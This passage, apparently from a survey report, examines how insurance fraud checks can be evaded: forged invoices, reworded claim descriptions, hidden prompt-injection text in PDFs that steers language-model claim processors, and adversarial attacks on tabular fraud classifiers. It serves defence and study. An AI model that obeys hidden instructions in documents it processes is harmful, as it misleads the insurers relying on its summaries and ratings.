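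Wong and colleagues found a similar gap. Their detector had an image-level F1 of about 99 on a sample of its own training images. On RTM, a collection that includes careful manual forgeries, it scored 20.7 for detection and 17.8 for localisation. It scored 78.2 for localisation on scanned receipts with AI-edited text, which again suggests that manual forgeries are harder. Their results also support the method behind TDoc-2.8M, which a separate team developed. Adding 25,028 forgeries made with that method raised the average localisation score on four outside datasets from 57.2 to 62.5.

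Koltsov, Vatolin and colleagues (2026), in *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report*, combined a visual detector with two vision-language models. The detector often wrongly flagged logos, stamps and seals, which are common on invoices, and also raised false alarms where the software had split a word by cutting the page into tiles. The team therefore ran it four times with the tiles in different positions and kept only the areas flagged every time. One vision-language model then used the surrounding text to reject doubtful areas, which raised the average overlap from 64.0% to 66.7%. A purely visual filter reduced it to 61.1%.

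The other vision-language model checked for contradictions that leave no visual trace, such as a total that does not match its parts, an impossible date or a malformed bank account number. The complete system scored 81.0 when tested on 100 of the team's own documents. That score covers all kinds of forgery, so it is hard to tell how often the model detected a wrong total.

### Checking the contents

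Once OCR has extracted the amounts, an insurer can use ordinary software instead of a vision-language model to add £250, £150 and £80 and compare the total with £1,480. The table gives the likely results of this and other checks, based on reasoning rather than measured detection rates.

| False document | Tampering detector | Arithmetic | Supplier records | Asking the repairer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
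| Only the total changed | May catch it | Catches it | Probably miss it | Catches it |
| Total, labour and VAT changed | May catch it | Misses it | May show unusual labour | Catches it |
| Wholly generated invoice | May find no altered area | Catches only bad sums | May show a false supplier or number | Catches it |
| Inflated invoice from a dishonest garage | Misses it | Misses it | May show unusual prices | Probably misses it |

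Checking the arithmetic would catch the running example if the charges are itemised and still visible. It would also flag some honest invoices because of misread digits, discounts or deposits, so a mismatch should lead to a question rather than a refusal.

To pass the check, the customer could raise the labour charge to £1,083.33 and the VAT to £246.67. This requires more edits, and each may leave a visual trace. The invoice would also show nearly 22 hours of work at £50 an hour, which is hard to believe for a dented bumper. Comparing the invoice with the damage-assessment model's estimate could expose the inflated labour charge.

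Supplier records are more useful against invented invoices than altered ones. The insurer can check whether the garage exists, whether its VAT number and bank details are right, and whether the invoice number fits its usual sequence. In the running example, all of these details are genuine because the customer changed only the amount.

The most reliable check is to ask the garage how much it charged under that invoice number. This works however well the customer edited the image, even if the whole invoice is fake. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends verifying the issuer, document number and underlying record through an authenticated channel, instead of relying on logos or reference numbers in the image. An insurer that phones the garage should therefore use the phone number in its own records, since a forger could have changed the one on the invoice.

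Calling every garage would delay payments and take up staff time. An insurer could instead check the arithmetic on every invoice and call the garage about any with errors, any that a tampering detector flags and any well above the damage estimate. It should also call about a random sample of the rest to estimate how many forgeries the automatic checks miss.

Checking an invoice with the garage doesn't work if the garage is part of the fraud. It can issue a real invoice for £1,480 and confirm it by phone, so the insurer would have to compare the bill with the damage, inspect the repair or look for a pattern across the garage's other claims.

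## Claim descriptions and hidden instructions read by language models

An insurer's software processes words as well as pictures: the customer's description of the accident and the text of any documents that come with it. In 2023, Luciano and colleagues thought this text was hard to attack. Someone can change thousands of pixels by amounts that nobody notices, but a changed word is visible, and the new sentence still has to be grammatical and mean the same thing. They therefore described insurers' text tools as "quite sheltered, for the time being". (They were more concerned about recorded speech, because an almost inaudible distortion can make speech-recognition software transcribe a completely different sentence.)

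*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) described TextFooler, a program that misled leading text classifiers by rewording the text they read, using only the classifiers' outputs. People who checked the altered texts found them legible, grammatical and similar in meaning to the originals. Rewording is now much easier because a language model can do it in seconds. Some insurers also now use language models to process claim files, and these models can follow instructions that a claimant has put in the file.

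### How rewording changes a fraud score

Insurers' models used text long before chatbots existed. According to *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), the traditional approach was to turn a description into numbers, such as counts of keywords, and add them to an ordinary statistical model. The simplest text classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights:

z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

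score = 100 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here xᵢ is the number of times word i appears, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. The second formula converts the sum to a score between 0 and 100. The classifier learns the weights from past claims, so a word gets a positive weight if it appeared more often in fraudulent claims than in honest ones, whatever the reason.

Suppose the constant is −1.8 and only four words have a weight: "bashed" (+1.0), "ASAP" (+1.5), "dented" (−0.6) and "promptly" (+0.2). Two customers could describe the same accident like this:

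| Description | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I bashed my bumper on a post. Please pay ASAP. | −1.8 + 1.0 + 1.5 = 0.7 | 67 |
| I dented my bumper on a post. Please pay promptly. | −1.8 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −2.2 | 10 |

With a threshold of 50, the first claim is referred and the second is not, although the facts are the same. A fraudster could benefit from this, but an honest customer can also come under suspicion for writing informally.

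Newer classifiers score the whole description together rather than one word at a time. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* explains that an encoder turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers that a model uses together. The meaning of each word then depends on its neighbours, but different wording still produces a different vector and possibly a different score. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) explains that attacks often replace, add or rewrite the words the classifier relies on most. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a language model decides how to change each text to mislead another language model while keeping the text natural and close to its original meaning, which Luciano and colleagues had considered the difficult part.

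Rewording a machine-written text to evade a detector doesn't always work. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) describes a classifier that adds up word weights and treats a sum above zero as a sign of machine writing. When the researchers replaced some heavily weighted words in one sample with synonyms, the sum was still 2.94. An online tool meant to make text look more human hardly changed the sample and left the sum above 11. Google's Gemini produced versions with a sum of about −0.3, but they were much shorter. This was a single example, but it illustrates a problem for fraudsters too, since an insurer may question a claim description that has lost half its details.

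### What tests on insurance text have covered

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers reworded insurance claims to lower their fraud scores. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) lists tests with adversarial scenarios as future work.

*Dialogue to Detection* (Akram, Htait and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at Aston University wrote with the appliance insurer Domestic & General, is the closest insurance study. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 500 customer descriptions, half of them fraudulent. They then trained a classifier based on BERT, a widely used encoder, and it correctly classified all 100 held-back descriptions. On synthetic phone calls in a different format, its accuracy was between 23% and 67%, yet its average confidence never fell below 87%. In one set of 250 calls, half of them fraudulent, it caught about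 95% of the frauds, but only about half of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged nearly every call.

The classifier failed in this test because the new transcripts differed from its training data, not because anyone was trying to deceive it. Akram and colleagues call the perfect result optimistic. The classifier also labelled a customer fraudulent with 99% confidence for writing that they needed to claim for a TV but did not remember when the incident happened, which an honest person could easily write.

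Their complete system relies less on wording. The description contributes 30% of the final score, the customer's voice another 30%, and structured data such as earlier payments and claims the remaining 40%. The text part looks for stories that closely resemble those in other customers' claims. The team did not test whether it would still find matches if a gang had a chatbot retell one story in many ways.

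*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), a study of fake social media accounts, suggests how much the other data in a claim can protect a fraud model. It measured detectors by AUROC, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the researchers rewrote all the bots' posts to match how humans use links, hashtags and capital letters, a text classifier fell from 0.842 to 0.785. A classifier based on the accounts' behaviour stayed at 0.981 because it did not use the text. A claimant who rewords a description likewise leaves the date of the policy and the number of earlier claims unchanged. But the rewriting in this study altered only surface features, so a language model that rewrote whole sentences might lower the text classifier's score further.

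Scam messages are probably closer to fraudulent claims, as both tell a false story to obtain money. An earlier study had found that rephrased scams misled the small language model Llama 8B, so *Scam Shield* (2025) used a language model to rephrase scams and retrained Llama 8B on 20,000 ordinary scams, rephrased scams and harmless messages. An insurer could do the same with descriptions from proven frauds, as long as it also rephrases honest descriptions. Otherwise the classifier may learn to treat rephrased text as fraudulent.

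### When honest claimants use chatbots

Many claimants now have a legitimate reason to send machine-written text. Someone who has trouble writing, or is filling in the form in a second language, can ask a chatbot to make the description clearer. Hughes (2026) notes in an opinion column, *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, that consumers increasingly use generative AI to navigate claims. But a chatbot may add a plausible detail that never happened, and the customer may submit it without checking. In *How the rise in AI claimants could change PI*, claims director Alex Barry (2026) sees a different effect in professional indemnity insurance, where claimants use AI to make sophisticated pseudo-legal demands.

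Insurers also worry about deliberate exaggeration. In *Axa's Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud*, Hughes (2026) reports that Axa's Karl Parr wants to make opportunistic fraud socially unacceptable. In Verisk's *Fraud in the age of gen AI*, a product manager says that generative AI shows fraudsters what insurers look for, and an investigator warns that fraudsters may try several insurers to find the weakest. Verisk gives no figures for how often this happens.

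Good grammar and a professional tone are therefore poor evidence of honesty, and signs of machine writing are poor evidence of fraud. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and 60% of fraudsters but only 40% of honest customers use a chatbot to write their claims. A perfect detector of machine writing would flag 12 fraudulent claims and 392 honest ones. Only about 3% of the flagged claims would be fraudulent, compared with 2% of all claims.

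In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a detector of machine-written text based on the encoder RoBERTa wrongly flagged 76.3% of formal texts by humans at its default threshold. Claimants often write formally to insurers, so their writing could be especially likely to be wrongly flagged. Detectors also miss edited machine text. *ARB* (2026) cites a study in which nearly perfect detectors lost about 12 to 13 percentage points of accuracy after ChatGPT's answers were translated, summarized or paraphrased.

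A writer can replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which a person won't notice but software treats as different characters. This evaded the RoBERTa detector in 41% of cases. Converting the lookalikes back to ordinary Latin letters before running the detector cut the rate to 2%. An insurer could add this fairly simple step before any text classifier, though it should leave customers' names as they wrote them in the claim record.

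Checking the facts in a description is more useful than judging its style, because a chatbot can make a false story more fluent without making its date match the garage's records. A handler can also compare the alleged time and place with the photographs, or ask a question that somebody who was there could answer.

### Instructions inside a claim file

A language model can also follow instructions planted in a claim document, which is called prompt injection. For example, an insurer may tell a model to summarise a claim and rate its fraud risk, then give it the customer's invoice. The model receives the insurer's instructions and the invoice as a single sequence of words, so if a sentence in the invoice asks the software for a favourable rating, the model may follow it as if it came from the insurer. A conventional classifier that uses word weights can't fail this way, because it would only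 add the weights of the extra words to its sum.

A hidden instruction might cause a model to give a wrong fraud rating or to leave an earlier claim for the same bumper out of its summary. A handler who relies on the summary would not know that the earlier claim was missing.

People have already put hidden instructions for AI systems in court filings. In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court sanctioned two lawyers for hiding white text on a white background in a petition, according to the legal alert *Prompt Injection Hacking*. In August, SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) described a similar American case. The plaintiff had used tiny white type to tell any AI system processing his filing to agree with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and withdrew his right to file electronically. Both attempts became public because somebody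 noticed them, so we can infer little from them about how often such attempts succeed.

On the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Moody relay a warning from Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, that hidden text could bias an AI summary of a brief. Lawyers later tested several models and found that only some quickly pointed out the hidden text. A model that notices hidden text may still act on it. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex an algebra quiz as a PDF whose text included an extra problem, invisible on the page. Both recognised that the document was odd but solved the hidden problem anyway.

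The closest financial example is *Prompt Injection Exploits Invisible PDF Text to Pass Credit Score Analysis*, a demonstration by the security company Snyk that used a mock banking application. None of these cases involved an insurer, and it is unclear how many insurers have tested their systems for this weakness.

### How a PDF can contain text that nobody sees

For each piece of text, a PDF stores the characters along with their font, size, colour and position, which a viewer uses to draw the page. Software that extracts the text may keep only the characters and so lose the information that shows whether a person could see them.

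Suppose a garage invoice shows repairs, VAT and a total of £480, and someone adds a sentence in white after the total. A claims handler still sees the same invoice, but the extracted text now includes a sentence addressed to the insurer's software. The sentence could also be too small to notice, beyond the edge of the page or underneath an image. A font can also draw shapes that don't match the stored characters, so a person sees one word and the software extracts another.

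Hidden text in a PDF can be legitimate, since many scanners add an invisible layer of text over the image of a page to make it searchable. An insurer that rejected every PDF with hidden text would reject many genuine invoices, so a detector has to check whether the hidden text differs from what is visible on the page.

### Detecting hidden text

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that detects hidden instructions by comparing a document's extracted text with the text OCR finds on the page. The tool first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble a short list of known injection phrases. When it finds one, it renders the part of the page where the passage should appear as an image and runs OCR on it. If the suspicious words are in the extracted text but not in the OCR result, the tool reports them as hidden. This method does not require knowing how someone hid the words.

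The tool PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 26 documents that Murray made to test different ways of hiding text. It also found them in all 113 real documents in his collection that contained hidden instructions, most of which were CVs and academic papers. It flagged none of six documents with visible instructions. But Murray found many of the real documents by searching the web for typical injection phrases, and PhantomLint looks for similar phrases, so it might miss an instruction written in the vocabulary of insurance claims.

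To measure false alarms, Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers from a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. The organisers had earlier reported hidden instructions in accepted papers. The instructions may have been removed before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them. The tool took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop, but would probably take less time on invoices, which are much shorter.

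*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) presents a larger test, with 29,322 one-page PDFs based on 4,983 original documents, including invoices, receipts and forms. A third of the files contain a hidden instruction. The rest are clean originals or "confounders", harmless variants that make it harder for a detector to succeed just by recognising that software has modified a file. All versions of a document are in either the training set or the test set, so a detector is not tested on near-copies of its training files.

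The main detector combines the extracted text with information about how the PDF draws it, such as whether the text is white or positioned outside the page. On 2,919 test files, it caught 971 of the 973 with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the other 1,946. PromptGuard, a detector that received only the extracted text, caught 25%. Thienpreecha and Subramanian conclude that systems built on language models should examine a PDF's structure before reducing the file to plain text.

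The false alarms were probably all among the confounders. On a balanced set of the 973 injected files and 973 confounders, the detector was 95.9% accurate, which means it made 80 errors. This equals the two missed instructions plus all 78 false alarms. If so, the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of the confounders and none of the clean originals. An insurer's false-alarm rate would depend on how many honest invoices have unusual formatting.

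Even a modest false-alarm rate matters because hidden instructions are presumably rare. If one invoice in 10,000 contained them, a detector with the overall rate of 4% would produce about 400 false alarms for each real case. PhantomLint's rate would produce about nine. The two tests used very different documents, so this does not show that PhantomLint is the better detector. An insurer should measure false-alarm rates on its own honest files before choosing one.

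A simple model that used only word frequencies classified every file in the CrackedPDFs test correctly, but it relied partly on markers that the benchmark's own software had put around the hidden text, which a real fraudster would not include. The main detector did not use these markers, but it had trouble with some unfamiliar ways of hiding text. When the instruction was spread across the page as an acrostic, the detector scored the injected file higher than its confounder only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. The benchmark does not test scans, attackers who adapt to the detector, or whether a language model would follow the hidden instructions.

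### Giving the model a picture of the page

An insurer can also avoid the extracted text and give a vision-language model a picture of each page as a person would see it. White text on white paper then disappears, as does text beyond the edge of the page. (The picture has to be a fair copy of what people see. Murray found that OCR software can sometimes read near-white text on white that a person can't.)

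Instructions visible on the page remain, for example in the small print of an invoice that no handler opens. Two recent papers tested whether models are less likely to follow an instruction in a picture than the same instruction in text. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Render Before Reading* that models should be less likely to follow the picture, because they learn to follow instructions mainly from text but learn to describe pictures. When models received one instruction as text and a conflicting one as a picture, they were 2 to 300 times more likely to follow the text, depending on the model.

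They then tested this as a defence, using attacks from two automated methods and from seven experts who spent 144 hours on the task. Each attack was meant to make an AI agent with banking tools do something its user had not requested. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of the collected attacks succeeded.

| Model | Untrusted content as text | Same content as a picture |
|---|---|---|
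| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Using pictures instead of plain text made every model safer, though it barely helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were safer with plain text than three of the other models were with pictures, so the choice of model can matter more than the defence.

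Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, found that the benefit also depends on what the model is instructed to do. They put instructions into 191 documents and had six models answer questions about the documents. Some instructions were to add a line to the answer, and others were to replace the answer with a fixed phrase.

| Model | Added line, text | Added line, picture | Replaced answer, text | Replaced answer, picture |
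|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% | 5.0% | 98.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% | 0% | 29.5% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 47.3% | 30.6% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 0% |

A replaced answer is the greater danger in a claims system because the fraudster could choose the verdict. An insurer that tested Qwen only with added lines would find a 5% success rate and might miss that replacement worked 78% of the time.

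Repeated attempts weakened the protection further. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of eight differently worded instructions worked. For Qwen, this shrank the gap between text and pictures in the line-adding attack from 37 percentage points to 3, but GPT-5-nano still benefited clearly from pictures. Larger type and sharper pictures also made Qwen replace its answer more often, by over 25 points each. Blurrier pictures are not a good solution, because they made Qwen's ordinary answers worse.

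The method loses some accuracy even with clear pictures. On questions that required combining two pieces of evidence, Qwen's score with pictures was only 62% of its score with text, though four of the other models lost little or nothing. Comparing an invoice total with a repair estimate is one such task. Zhang and colleagues found that two of three models scored 9 to 10 points lower on editing code, where a single misread character can ruin the result. A misread digit in a policy number or price could be just as harmful.

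Many claim documents are already pictures, such as a phone photo of an invoice. Zhang and colleagues note that their defence adds nothing for these, since the instruction is already in a picture. An insurer can accidentally lose the benefit of the picture format if it runs OCR on the photo and gives the text to a language model. Qwen followed 42% of the instructions to add a line or change the format when Liu and colleagues gave it OCR text, compared with 1% when they gave it the picture.

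Because neither detectors nor pictures stop every attack, an insurer should also limit what a successful attack can do. It could use the language model only to fill in fields such as the date, the part and the amount, and leave the payment decision to separate software and staff. A hidden instruction might then falsify the amount but could not approve the claim, and a call to the garage could still reveal the false figure.

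## Fraud scores calculated from claim records

Besides the photos and documents, an insurer has information about the customer and the policy, such as when cover began, what the car is worth and how many claims there have been. A fraud classifier can combine this structured data (information in fixed fields, like spreadsheet columns) with the results of the photo and document checks. Someone who wants a lower fraud score can therefore change the entries on the claim form as well as the pictures or the wording.

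### Joining the evidence in one score

One way to combine the evidence is to turn it all into numbers and give them to a single model. *Evi-VN* (2026) does this with pictures and text about damaged products, using 96 numbers that describe the image, 14 statistics about the pixels and 128 numbers from the text. It leaves out details such as file size, which might identify the fakes in a test set without revealing anything about the damage. Another part of the system uses links between claims that share a user, item or location.

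An insurer can also score each kind of evidence separately and add up the weighted scores, as Akram and colleagues do for descriptions, voice recordings and structured data. Suppose a motor insurer does this with photos, documents and records:

score = 0.3 × photos + 0.3 × documents + 0.4 × records

Suppose a bumper claim scores 80 for photos, 20 for documents and 30 for records. With weights of 30%, 30% and 40%, the total is 24 + 6 + 12 = 42. This is above the threshold of 40, so the claim goes to an investigator. If the claimant instead submits more convincing fake photos that score only 10, the total falls to 21 and the claim passes.

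The weights also limit how much any one check can contribute. A claim that scores 100 on photos, 0 on documents and 20 on records gets a total of only 38, so it passes despite the highest possible photo score. An insurer that combines scores this way should refer any claim that scores very high on even one check.

*Benchmarking Multimodal AutoML for Tabular Data with Text Fields* (2021) compared ways of combining text with structured fields, though not specifically for insurance. The best neural network processed text and structured fields separately and joined them late. Combining its predictions with those of conventional models worked better than converting the text to numbers for the conventional models to use. Akram and colleagues cite motor insurance systems that improved by combining images, text and structured fields, but note a lack of benchmarks that other researchers can use. The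 published attacks below involve only structured fields.

### Which fields a claimant can change

*An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (2023) lists typical fields in a motor claim, including the car's age and value, the type of cover, the months between the start of the contract and the accident, and the bonus-malus level (a rating based on claims history that raises or lowers the premium). The table adds other fields. Its last column contains reasoning about a typical insurer rather than measured results.

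| Field | Where it comes from | Can the claimant change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Date, place and type of accident | Claim form | Yes, if the photos and other evidence still fit |
| Amount claimed | Claim form or garage | Yes, but it has to match the invoice |
| Photo and document scores | The insurer's models | Indirectly, by changing the files |
| Occupation or hobbies | Application for cover | Yes, but usually only before the claim |
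| Car's age and value | Application, registration data | Rarely, if the insurer checks them |
| Months since cover began | Insurer's records | Only by waiting to claim |
| Bonus-malus level, earlier claims | Insurer's records | No, except by changing insurer or using another person's policy |
| Links to other claims | Calculated by the insurer | Partly, for example with a new phone number |

Some of these are aggregated features, which software calculates from several past events. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) that payment fraud detectors usually rely on such features, and that this limits attackers, who can choose the amount of the next payment but cannot change the account's past payments.

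### The attack with a reported 99% success rate

Pang and Li (2025), in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, report the highest success rate for an attack on insurance records. Despite the title, the fields they name describe car accidents. They trained several fraud classifiers, then trained a network called a generator to turn random numbers into claim records that a classifier would accept as genuine. The generator learned from the output of a surrogate model and did not need access to the classifier's internals.

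They report 99% success against two classifiers. One was XGBoost, a common method that adds up the results of many small decision trees, and the other was an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences.

The dataset has 1,000 records with 38 fields. It appears to be a public file that *Investigation into Vehicle Insurance Claims Fraud* (Hughes, Gorst and colleagues, 2024) describes field by field. The file labels 753 claims as genuine and 247 as fraudulent, so a program that called every claim genuine would be 75.3% accurate. Pang and Li's best classifier, XGBoost, was 82.5% accurate, and their LSTM 75.0%.

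Pang and Li tested the classifiers on 200 of the records, and their published scores can be used to estimate how each one classified the claims. The support vector machine (SVM), another standard classifier, had an accuracy of 74.5% and an F1 of 0.636. If 149 of the 200 claims were genuine, a model that called them all genuine would get exactly these scores, with F1 averaged over both classes and weighted by class size. The other results also fit a test set of 149 genuine claims and 51 frauds, if the LSTM's F1 is for the fraud class alone. The last two columns are reconstructed from these assumptions.

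| Classifier | Reported accuracy | Frauds caught, of 51 | False alarms, of 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 82.5% | 29 | 13 |
| LightGBM (also made of decision trees) | 82.0% | 31 | 16 |
| LSTM | 75.0% | 18 | 17 |
| SVM | 74.5% | 0 | 0 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 70.0% | 6 | 15 |
| Calling every claim genuine | 74.5% | 0 | 0 |

If this is right, XGBoost missed 22 of the 51 frauds (43%) and the SVM missed all of them, even without an attack. A high attack success rate means less against classifiers this weak.

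Accuracy is even less informative at a real insurer, where fraud is rarer. *Comparison of Tree-Based Learning Methods for Fraud Detection* uses data from an anonymous company, in which 3,199 of 159,045 claims (2.01%) were fraudulent. A model that labelled every claim genuine would be 98% accurate without detecting any fraud.

The public file is also probably at least partly invented, although its download page, *insurance_claims* (Aqqad, 2023), attributes the claims to various insurance providers. Of the 1,000 policyholders, 430 have a law degree, a medical degree or a PhD, and base-jumping is a more common hobby than basketball.

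This makes the classifiers' most important features hard to interpret. Both XGBoost and the LSTM relied most on incident severity, but the insured person's hobbies ranked second for the LSTM and third for XGBoost. The LSTM's third most important field was the ZIP code, which has 995 different values in 1,000 claims. A model can learn little that applies to new claims from a field that is different for almost every customer, so the LSTM had probably memorised some of its training records. An insurer that finds hobbies ranked this high should check whether the model has learned a real sign of fraud or a quirk in its data.

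### Are the generated records possible frauds?

Pang and Li do not report checking whether their generated records could describe real claims. The public file follows several rules that a generator could easily break. In the rows that Hughes and colleagues print, the total claim is always the sum of the injury, property and vehicle claims. Thefts, damage to parked cars and single-vehicle collisions also appear always to involve one vehicle, because these types account for 94, 84 and 403 claims, and their sum, 581, is exactly the number of claims that involve one vehicle. A simple check on the claim form could reject a generated record of a two-vehicle theft, or one with a $50,000 total whose parts added up to $20,000, before the fraud classifier scored it.

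A record can also be possible without being fraudulent. In a real evasion attack, somebody starts with a false claim and changes details that don't matter to the fraud, such as the reported time of the accident, while keeping the false damage and most of the money claimed. Pang and Li's generator starts with random numbers, so it could succeed by producing ordinary small claims that a classifier would be right to accept.

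The success rate is also unclear. Pang and Li define it as the share of "batches deceiving stability" among the batches sent, but don't explain how many records in a batch have to deceive the classifier. The 99% is therefore weak evidence of how many real frauds would go undetected. A more useful test would start with frauds that XGBoost had caught, change only the fields a claimant controls, and count how many then passed and were still worth money to the claimant.

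The comparison with random noise has a similar problem. The strongest noise reduced XGBoost's accuracy to 7%, but it could move each field by 0.5. If the fields run from 0 to 1, as is common after this kind of preparation, that is half the range. A change that large could make it a different claim, for example by turning a new customer into a customer of almost 20 years.

### Sony's attack on a deployed system

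A team at Sony had dealt with some of these problems four years earlier in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021). They used a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, of which 300 had been rejected as too risky. They treated the rejected applications as frauds and trained an XGBoost classifier to recognise them. It caught 82 in the test set, and the team tried to alter each of these until the classifier accepted it.

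At first, every attack failed because the standard attack software used the wrong threshold for refusing applications. It stopped changing an application once the score fell below 0.5, but Sony's classifier refused anything above 0.192. The software therefore counted an altered application with a score of 0.4 as a success, although the classifier still refused it. When the team gave the software the real threshold, all three attack methods succeeded on every application.

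The low threshold also shows why accuracy can mislead. On the data used to set the threshold, lowering it raised the share of risky applications caught from 38.1% to 95.2% but reduced accuracy from 75.7% to 60.0%. Accepting every application would have been about 70% accurate. An insurer that chose its threshold by accuracy alone might reject a setting that catches far more fraud, though the extra false alarms also matter.

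Many of the early altered applications contained impossible values, such as a fraction where only a whole number made sense. With one method, 87% of the altered values were unrealistic. The team then corrected each value to a permitted type during the attack, and the attack still succeeded every time. Next, the team stopped the attack from changing four fields: age, credit history, personal status and sex, and other debtors or guarantors. The success rate did not fall, because changing the remaining 16 fields was enough to change the decision.

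The team also preferred changes that staff were unlikely to notice. With one method, this reduced changes to fields that staff would normally check from 592 to 214 across all the applications. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. A bank could presumably verify that field, so the attack's success in practice would depend on whether anyone did.

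The team also tested a deployed system by repeating the process on a confidential fraud problem. Assuming that an attacker had the training data, it used that data to build a surrogate model and altered fraudulent transactions until the surrogate accepted them. It then submitted 44 of these transactions to the real system, which gave 35 of them lower scores than their unaltered versions but automatically accepted only 6 (13.6%). With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%.

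The gap between 100% and 13.6% has a few likely causes. In the laboratory, the attack software could test each change on the model it was trying to deceive. The deployed system may have used other features or a different threshold, so a transaction just below the surrogate's threshold could still be above the real one. Cartella and colleagues suggest aiming for a lower score on the surrogate to leave more margin, which might raise the success rate, though few fraudsters would have the training data.

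For an insurer, 13.6% is the more relevant figure, although the system's purpose is secret and may have nothing to do with insurance. That rate would still be serious if each accepted transaction were worth thousands of pounds and failed attempts had few consequences for the fraudster. A failed insurance claim usually has worse consequences than a failed card payment, because it puts somebody's name in an investigator's file.

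### Rules that connect the fields

Sony's method kept each value realistic but did not enforce rules that connect one field to another. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, describe four kinds of rule that an altered record may have to follow. In a motor claim, they might look like this:

- The attacker cannot change some fields, such as the start date of the policy.
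- A value has to stay within its limits, so a repair cannot cost less than nothing.
- Each field has a type, so a claim cannot involve 1.4 vehicles.
- Fields have to agree with each other, so labour, parts and tax have to add up to the total.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much these rules affect a robustness test. Their benchmark covers real and simulated card fraud, online payment fraud and loan default, and is unrelated to an image collection of the same name used in *Evi-VN*. It does not cover insurance, but loan applications resemble claims in that the customer controls some fields and the company controls others.

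Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network with a version of the repeated gradient attack used on images. They compared three ways of handling the dataset's rules. The first was to attack freely and discard impossible records afterwards. The second was to repair each record after every step of the attack so that it followed the main rules. The third and strictest also stopped the attack from changing fields outside the attacker's control. A record counted as a success if it changed the model's decision and followed all the rules. The table gives the average number of successes over three runs.

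| Dataset | Filtering afterwards | Repair during the attack | Repair and attacker limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The big difference on loans comes largely from one formula. If L is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months, then:

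monthly payment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has a payment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the loan to $9,500, the payment should fall to $315.54. But an unconstrained attack changes the payment separately, in whatever direction affects the model most. The result will almost never equal $315.54, so the filter discards nearly every record. Repairing the record means recalculating the payment after each step. The attack can then continue from a possible loan, using the fields that still help it.

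An insurer that tested its model with the filter would find about four successful attacks among roughly 26,800 test loans and might conclude that the model was safe. With repair and attacker limits, the same model failed on more than one loan in ten. Simonetto and colleagues had already built a similar repair step into their attack in 2024, so the figure of 3.7 is better understood as the result of a poor test than as the best earlier attackers could do.

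Zeng and colleagues counted any change of decision as a success, so the 2,832 successes include sound loans that the model now classified as risky, which would not help a borrower. The model was also weak before the attack, with a PR-AUC of 0.308 compared with about 0.20 for a random ranking. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is essentially the average precision used for damage models, applied to a ranked list of records. The free attack lowered it to 0.105, which is worse than random.

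More rules can protect a model if they are hard enough to satisfy. Simonetto and colleagues' gradient attack reduced one loan model's accuracy on rejected loans from 68.3% to 0.2%, while two older attacks did not reduce it. But the same attack had no effect on five models that detect malicious network traffic, where 360 rules connect the fields. The paper also describes a stronger attack that adds a slower search, so the gradient attack's failure doesn't prove that those models are safe.

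### Opposite effects of limiting the attacker

The attack on loans had more successes when the attacker controlled fewer fields, because every altered record was then possible. The published rates imply that the attack changed about 2,830 decisions both with and without the limits. Without them, about a quarter of the altered records broke some other rule, for example by giving a borrower more open accounts than total accounts. The limits froze fields like these. Altering the fields that a borrower can influence, such as income or loan amount, was enough to change the decisions.

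For online payments, the limits reduced the attack's successes from 93.7 to 4.3. The model here relied heavily on features that the payment company calculates and a fraudster cannot edit. With the limits in place, the attack reduced PR-AUC only slightly, from 0.433 to 0.412.

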